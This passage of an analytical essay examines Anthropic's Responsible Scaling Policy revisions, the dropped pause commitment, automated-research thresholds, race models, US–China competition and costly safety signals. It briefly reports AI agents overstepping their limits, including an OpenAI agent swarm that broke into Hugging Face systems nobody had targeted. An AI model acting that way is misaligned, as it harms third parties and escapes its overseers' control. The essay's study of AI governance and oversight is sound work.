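The older versions already addressed that problem. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards once a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were always conditional in principle. In their account, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow, but since the rewrite it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

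The default matters most when evidence is poor, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of the situations in Appendix A applies. Uncertainty about rivals now leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas under the old rule it left the stronger ones.

### The argument over the dropped pause

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that ASL-3 had taken great effort to put in place and that RAND's Level 5, the highest, was not currently possible. A promise to reach that level before going further could therefore have required Anthropic to stop for years.

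Anthropic also says that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could stop the company's work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not, and the company can then avoid a pause without breaking any rules.

Williams and Freund first viewed the rewrite negatively, then more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep the commitment and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the commitment and use the exception for competitors, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the commitment openly, explain why and report more. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

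However, their preference for honesty depends on a belief they say they already held, that Anthropic would probably not have paused. If they are right, the 2023 policy overstated what Anthropic was prepared to do, and this gap existed well before February 2026. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

That impression may have helped Anthropic hire. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei does not name the pause commitment, so this is only weak evidence that it helped with hiring. His point is that good practices spread, because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic.

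The critics' best point is that the old promise gave Anthropic a reputational reason to be careful, since breaking it would have embarrassed the company and might have led regulators to step in. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to everyone else. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable but still justify a release. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

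They suggest several commitments that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a very capable model. These would have been much less burdensome than a pause. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That may be true, but it depends partly on companies such as Anthropic.

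*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of nine reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, which includes version 3.0 of the policy. Calvin also objected that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the internal use of models. Anthropic says it keeps legal requirements in separate documents so that the main policy can concentrate on the worst risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Because the compliance framework is separate from the main policy, Anthropic can break the main policy without necessarily breaking the law.

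Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, including its support for SB 53. He has since written that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made these sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Even if Amodei is right about all of them, these past choices don't show what Anthropic is now committed to doing.

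### The threshold for automated research

The clearest evidence on timing comes from the AI research thresholds. Version 2.2 had two, and a model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with the wrong goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

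On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. A model would cross the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

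Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day, so it was not simply avoiding the work. An affirmative case would have involved much of the same analysis, but Anthropic would also have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. By contrast, it can publish a Risk Report that calls the risks high and carry on.

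Anthropic then changed the remaining threshold twice. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a company crosses the threshold when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by about 81 (9 × 9).

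In April, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose models would now improve by 10 points a year without such help, and the fastest earlier pace was 15. A pace of 20 points, double the expected pace, meets the April test, but the July test requires 30, double the fastest earlier pace.

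Anthropic explained the change with a different case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to 5 points a year and AI tools only kept it at 10. Under the April wording, that would count as a doubling, even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, not steady progress. This is a good reason for a change, but the new wording also raised the threshold for cases in which progress had sped up, such as the 20-point year in the example.

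Outside researchers at METR soon applied the definition, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

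Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and said the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". METR had seen confidential data, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot fully check those conclusions.

METR published its work on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Playtech's *Anthropic a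 declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, says that on 2 November Anthropic had said only that it might be approaching the threshold.

The announcement supports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once crossing the threshold no longer threatened to stop its work, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed based on a forecast, without waiting for a released model that clearly qualified. But Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. METR had just published its findings, and companies that mislead investors in a share filing can face lawsuits.

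Under the 2025 versions, a model with this ability would have required at least ASL-4 security. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or rely on the exception for competitors. Under the July version, a required delay depends mainly on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Such evidence may be hard to find, since OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher.

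Anthropic might tighten the rules again. In the earlier filing, it said it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of that work.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

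Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months before OpenAI, in version 2.0 of its policy. Since February 2026, OpenAI's clause has been stricter in one respect, because OpenAI must make a public announcement before it departs from its normal safeguards. Anthropic does not have to announce when it leaves an industry recommendation unmet, although it should disclose this in its Risk Reports. However, Anthropic needs the approval of its board and the Trust if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little risk.

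Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It did not specify which competitors counted, how they would have to behave, or whether it would disclose its decision. A year later, Anthropic also separated its recommendations for the industry from its own commitments, but it listed what it would do regardless of others.

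All three companies can defend such clauses by arguing that a safeguard achieves less if the same danger is available from a competitor. But if each company may relax its safeguards after another does, one careless release could lower the standard at all of them. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's limits this decline but does not prevent it. Anthropic hopes that its promise to match competitors' better safeguards will raise standards instead.

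### Where the signs of drift point

One sign of drift is that an organisation changes its reasons for a decision while the decision stays the same. Anthropic has always intended to keep building frontier models, and in 2023 it already cited competition as one reason for a possible exception. Competition then took on a larger role in the policy. It applied to an emergency in version 1.0 and to any rival without equivalent safeguards in version 2.0, and it shaped the whole structure of the policy in version 3.0. This trend is meaningful because the versions are public documents of the same kind, written for the same readers. It suggests drift, but Anthropic could also have written the same texts if it had gradually learned that rivals would not follow its example.

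In version 3.0, Anthropic explains why losing its competitive position would harm safety, so keeping that position counts as a linked secondary aim. The policy also requires Anthropic to examine that link in some Risk Reports by explaining the benefits of staying at the frontier. This evidence points to revision. However, the examination is compulsory only after Anthropic itself has found that the industry's risk is high, and the company has an interest in the answer.

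Timing is the strongest evidence of drift. Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule that threshold out, and dropped the general commitment less than nine months before announcing that it had met a more serious threshold. It also narrowed the security rule eight days before ASL-3 first applied. Karnofsky did identify a real fault in the old rule, which was that it might require unachievable security. But Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a situation that it said did not yet exist, so no new event explains why the change had to come in February.

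Anthropic replaced the commitment it removed with new duties. The Risk Reports cover models that the public cannot use, METR has published a critical review of one, and Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals early. Anthropic also gave outsiders 11 weeks with its internal data, which makes it unlikely that the company cared only about appearances. However, the new duties mainly require Anthropic to investigate and disclose, whereas the old commitment prohibited certain actions.

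Anthropic has two written conditions for stopping, both in Appendix A. Both depend on competitors, and neither applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. In that case Anthropic's leaders decide, and they say they would strongly consider a pause. The 2023 policy was supposed to settle that decision before they had a commercial lead to lose.

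## The argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because it thought a developer that stopped alone would lose its influence over how safely others build AI. This reason is part of a longer argument that OpenAI has also used since its founding. The argument is that a company makes AI safer by holding a leading market position, which is a means-end link on a large scale. It can justify *racing*, which means developing or releasing faster, or with less safety work, because a rival might get there first.

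Much of the argument appears in the developers' own texts, including OpenAI's Charter and Altman's 2015 message about Google. The fullest recent version is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive says he helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry. It would publish safety techniques that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract staff and push competitors to match them. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

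Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. The total risk is lower with a careful developer among the leaders.
3. The developer needs a place at the very front to have this effect.
4. Its presence does not speed up its rivals enough to cancel the gain.
5. When safety and its own position conflict, it will choose safety.

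A careful developer could lower the risk by reaching a dangerous level of capability first and handling it well, or by improving how its rivals behave. Amodei relies on the second route and says the aim is not to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises should be much less sure of the conclusion. If the premises were independent, the chance that all are true would be 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). They are probably not independent, and some are matters of degree, but the whole argument needs better evidence than any single premise does.

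### Will somebody build it anyway?

Several American and Chinese companies build models near the frontier. If one closed, most of its researchers and customers would go to the others. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He argues that technologies follow money and that regulation changes where the money is. Governments have already delayed leading developers' releases, though not their development work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay another's full rollout after officials examined its capabilities. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator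 Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A developer can reply that it cannot pass laws and that its withdrawal would stop nobody else, which is a good reply but leaves out timing. Amodei says in his September essay that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. If he is right, a company that brings those capabilities forward by a year does serious harm, even if somebody else would have built them eventually. The argument for staying at the frontier therefore requires that somebody else would build powerful AI at about the same time, which is much harder to show than that somebody would build it eventually.

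### What a careful leader adds

Competitors copy Anthropic, as they did with its safety framework. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

A company can copy another's promise without fully keeping it. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also questions Amodei's claim that recruits spread good practices by telling other companies why they chose Anthropic. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

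Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the "top" may be too low. He believes Anthropic's standards are inadequate, so the industry could match them and still be dangerous. Amodei acknowledges that AI agents at Anthropic have been involved in incidents similar to, but less severe than, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to target.

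Careful developers also say they need frontier models to be able to study them. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models can teach researchers a great deal. This is a strong argument for working with frontier models, but not necessarily for building them. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal work for 11 weeks without creating another competitor. However, they needed Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decided what they could publish. If no frontier developer were willing to give outside researchers access, they might not be able to do this work at all.

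### How far ahead must it be?

Amodei says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, which can "pull others upward with more force", but he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This concession matters because it means a company could give up some of its position and still keep some influence.

Anthropic's history supports the footnote. It published its safety framework in September 2023, when most observers considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the most capable model. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that March, Anthropic said it did not want to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic evidently thought then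 that it could pursue its mission from slightly behind the frontier.

The best reason to want first place is that a lead gives a developer time. With a year's lead, it can spend six months on extra tests and stay in front, but a two-week lead is too short for that.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

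A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters in the race. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the winner, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it would now win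 with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is how much each team dislikes losing to another. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

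The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity between teams because they mind losing more. It usually also rises with the number of teams. For example, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team in a crowded race has little chance of winning, so it gives up little by making its own AI less safe. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner of a large field is rarely a weak team that had to cut safety to win.

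In these examples, teams that know more take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues state this as a general result in their abstract, but their formulas allow exceptions. For example, with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when they know everyone's.

The model supports the idea that a lead lets a developer choose more safety, but only if the lead is large or the rivals are friendly. With public capabilities and enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Real leads seem to be short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned and hostile article, reports Amodei's view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

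The model's results cannot settle whether a careful developer should compete. With enmity of 1, µ of 2 and no information, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent, which also seems to count against joining the race at all. But every team in the model is equally willing to cut safety, whereas the case for a careful developer depends on its being different. The model also assumes a single winner and a single dangerous moment, and it leaves out regulators and the possibility that one team's safety research could help another.

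### Does it speed up its rivals?

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". For example, Google reportedly lowered its standards for launching AI products within about four months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other companies to pursue it too, along with any good practices they copy.

A developer can answer that its rivals have plenty of other reasons to hurry. ChatGPT already showed investors that chatbots could be popular, so one more competitor may make little difference now. This argument is more plausible for a company in fourth place than for Anthropic, which Karpf describes as currently winning the race.

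An example with invented numbers shows why the size of this effect matters. Suppose that without the careful developer, a rival builds the first dangerously capable AI and runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The careful developer would run an 8 per cent risk, and if it competes at the frontier, it has a 40 per cent chance of building that AI first. If its rivals behave as before, the total risk is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 per cent. The table shows the total risk when one or two assumptions change at a time.

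| What the careful developer does | Its own risk | Rivals' risk | Its chance of being first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Competes; rivals do not react | 8% | 20% | 40% | 15.2% |
| Competes; rivals copy its safety work | 8% | 17% | 40% | 13.4% |
| Competes; rivals hurry a little | 8% | 25% | 40% | 18.2% |
| Competes; rivals hurry a lot | 8% | 30% | 40% | 21.2% |
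| Stays just behind; rivals copy and do not hurry | 8% | 17% | 10% | 16.1% |
| Competes; rivals hurry a little; it becomes as careless as they were | 20% | 25% | 40% | 23.0% |

Staying at the frontier is no longer the safer choice when the developer's presence raises its rivals' risk above 28 per cent. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within a few percentage points, so two honest people could easily reach opposite conclusions. The people best placed to make the estimate work for the developer, and many own shares in it. Staying just behind the frontier is also safer than competing at it if the leader makes its rivals hurry even a little.

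### Will it choose safety?

As the last row of the table shows, much depends on how the developer behaves under pressure. Amodei says that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover it was wrong.

Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all. The shares went on sale in November, so many more people now stand to lose money if the company stops.

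Amodei partly agrees about self-regulation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that no one should trust it "as a complete solution", and he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic too. A company that asks for outside control admits that its own choices may not be reliable enough, but a company that cared about safety and worried about drifting would also ask for it.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If safety requires at least 60 days, Anthropic is presumably waiting only 14 because of its market position. Anthropic could answer that waiting longer on its own would only let a less careful company pass it. That defence assumes that Anthropic has to stay at the very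 front, which Amodei's footnote makes less certain.

### When the rival is a country

Governments and developers make the same argument about nations, usually the United States and China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, even perfectly safe AI could be a disaster for freedom if a dictatorship controlled the most powerful system. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

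In the race model, a country that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1. If both countries think this way, their incentive to cut safety is strongest. Their fear of each other's success may be justified, but acting on it makes an accident more likely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge who studies the risks of AI, has criticised the national argument for years. In a 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, he argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages people to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he questioned whether there was good evidence that China's government was racing towards superintelligence. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which American developers press on for fear of losing to China,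 as speculative science fiction.

Defenders of the national argument can reply that a government might hide such a programme, and that Chinese companies are highly capable whatever their government intends. Estimates of the American lead vary. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei saying that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, while Alberto considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei underestimates the lead.

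The difference matters for Amodei's own proposal. If the lead is nine months, American developers produce two new generations of models a year, and each legally required wait delays them by a full 75 days, they would lose about five months a year and China would catch up in less than two years. The real loss should be smaller, because the wait would only stop a new model from helping to build its successors, and other work could continue.

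Even if the United States must stay ahead of China, its companies do not have to race each other. The country could also protect its lead by slowing China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Rivals can steal or distil only what a leader has already built, so the leader's own work can speed them up unintentionally.

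The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and keep China out of the global governance of AI. There is still some hope for cooperation, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Slowing down together

Many people inside the companies now say they need help to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

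The letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It calls for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, so executives could sign it without changing any plans. Fortune called its wording careful and slightly vague.

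Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. A company would then have no reason to slow down even with proof that a rival had, and only a penalty could make it do so. But the companies may instead be in what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each would gladly slow down if it were sure that the others would too. In that case, reliable inspection could be enough to get them to slow down.

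OpenAI's account fits the assurance game better. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports their argument that, without common standards, a developer that slows down alone cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Amodei's second essay, published a few hours earlier, fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compulsory rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public.

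OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and has decided to publish its own results. In the race model, such information can increase the danger, because companies that know how close they are may take more risks. But the race model does not include agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

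Critics disagree about whether Amodei's plan does too much or too little. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam told readers that rules for frontier companies would let incumbents shut out newcomers. AI safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Both could be right, since a rule can be expensive for a newcomer to follow and still too weak to stop those advances.

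### What would make it stop?

A company that treats its place at the frontier as a means to safety should be able to say when it would give that place up. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the American atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, but he left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt, because the work no longer served his purpose.

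A developer's records should contain a condition for stopping and evidence that somebody has checked whether it applies. OpenAI has promised in writing to stop and assist a careful rival, and Anthropic has set out two duties to delay, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any check of whether its promise applies.

The statements of November 2026 are less specific. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him. His proposed law would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and it would let a public agency set those thresholds. According to Diario TI, he also describes Anthropic's current measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

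OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

None of these conditions covers the effect on rivals, on which the verdict in the invented example depended. A developer could study that effect by recording whether rivals brought forward their own launches or cut their testing after each of its major launches. It could promise in advance to delay its next model if they did so after three major launches in a row. Rivals keep their schedules secret, but evaluators working inside several companies could collect the evidence without revealing the details.

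No frontier developer appears to have published a study of this kind. American officials in 1965 likewise seldom checked their claims about credibility. The developers' argument may still be sound, but without such a study they cannot reliably tell if it stops being sound.

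## Decisions of 2026 that cost the developer something

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions that lost them business or delayed their work. These decisions are evidence against drift if the companies made them for safety. Anthropic lost military business because it kept two limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models, and it paused part of its training. OpenAI interrupted its training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its prospectus for investors includes the company's own account of what it gives up for safety.

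### What a sacrifice can prove

Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it reveals a quality because people without that quality would not think the action worth what they would have to give up. Michael Spence set out the idea in a 1973 paper on job markets. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught her nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to finish.

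In an example with invented numbers, two AI developers can each refuse a contract worth 10 units of profit, and refusing would improve either developer's reputation. The careful developer also values avoiding the harm from the contract at 7 units, while the indifferent one places no value on this.

| | Reputation gain worth 6 | Reputation gain worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, so it refuses | 12 + 7 − 10 = 9, so it refuses |
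| Indifferent developer | 6 − 10 = −4, so it accepts | 12 − 10 = 2, so it refuses |

When the reputation gain is 6, only the careful developer refuses, so an observer can infer its motive, but when the gain is 12, both developers refuse and the observer learns nothing. A sacrifice therefore distinguishes the two only if the company loses more than everything else it gets from the decision. The relevant loss is the one managers expected when they decided, because a punishment that surprised them is weak evidence of why they acted.

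A reputation for safety is valuable to a developer. A business that lets an AI program work inside its own systems needs to trust the supplier, and Anthropic's customers can leave easily. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that many of them have no long-term contract, and that the five largest provided about 25 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Staff care about safety too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its values because it wants to keep talented employees.

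Caution can also save a company from ruinous lawsuits. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so the company might have to pay for the damage itself. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

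Companies may also be cautious because officials are watching. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's decision. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a demand from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to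 drop these limits, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries and can use it to stop military contractors from using Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the department suggested it could force the company to drop the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry.

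The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), she found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by acting "based on a desire to make a public example" of it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates, and did not require evidence of malice. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

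Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have been better for Anthropic's sales, and at least one rival, Google, agreed to "any lawful purpose". If the uses Anthropic refused are dangerous, as it believes, refusing better served its stated objective of developing AI responsibly. The objective therefore conflicted with revenue, and Anthropic chose the objective. Its reason was on record in February, before the designation.

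The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. The contract itself was small next to Anthropic's revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but a large loss helps its case in court. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

Anthropic has kept the limits for nine months since it learned what they would cost. That counts in its favour, but less than it might, because by March the company had taken a famous public stand. Giving in then would have damaged its standing with the employees and customers who admired the refusal. Giving in would have been better for revenue, but refusing served both the safety objective and the company's reputation for safety.

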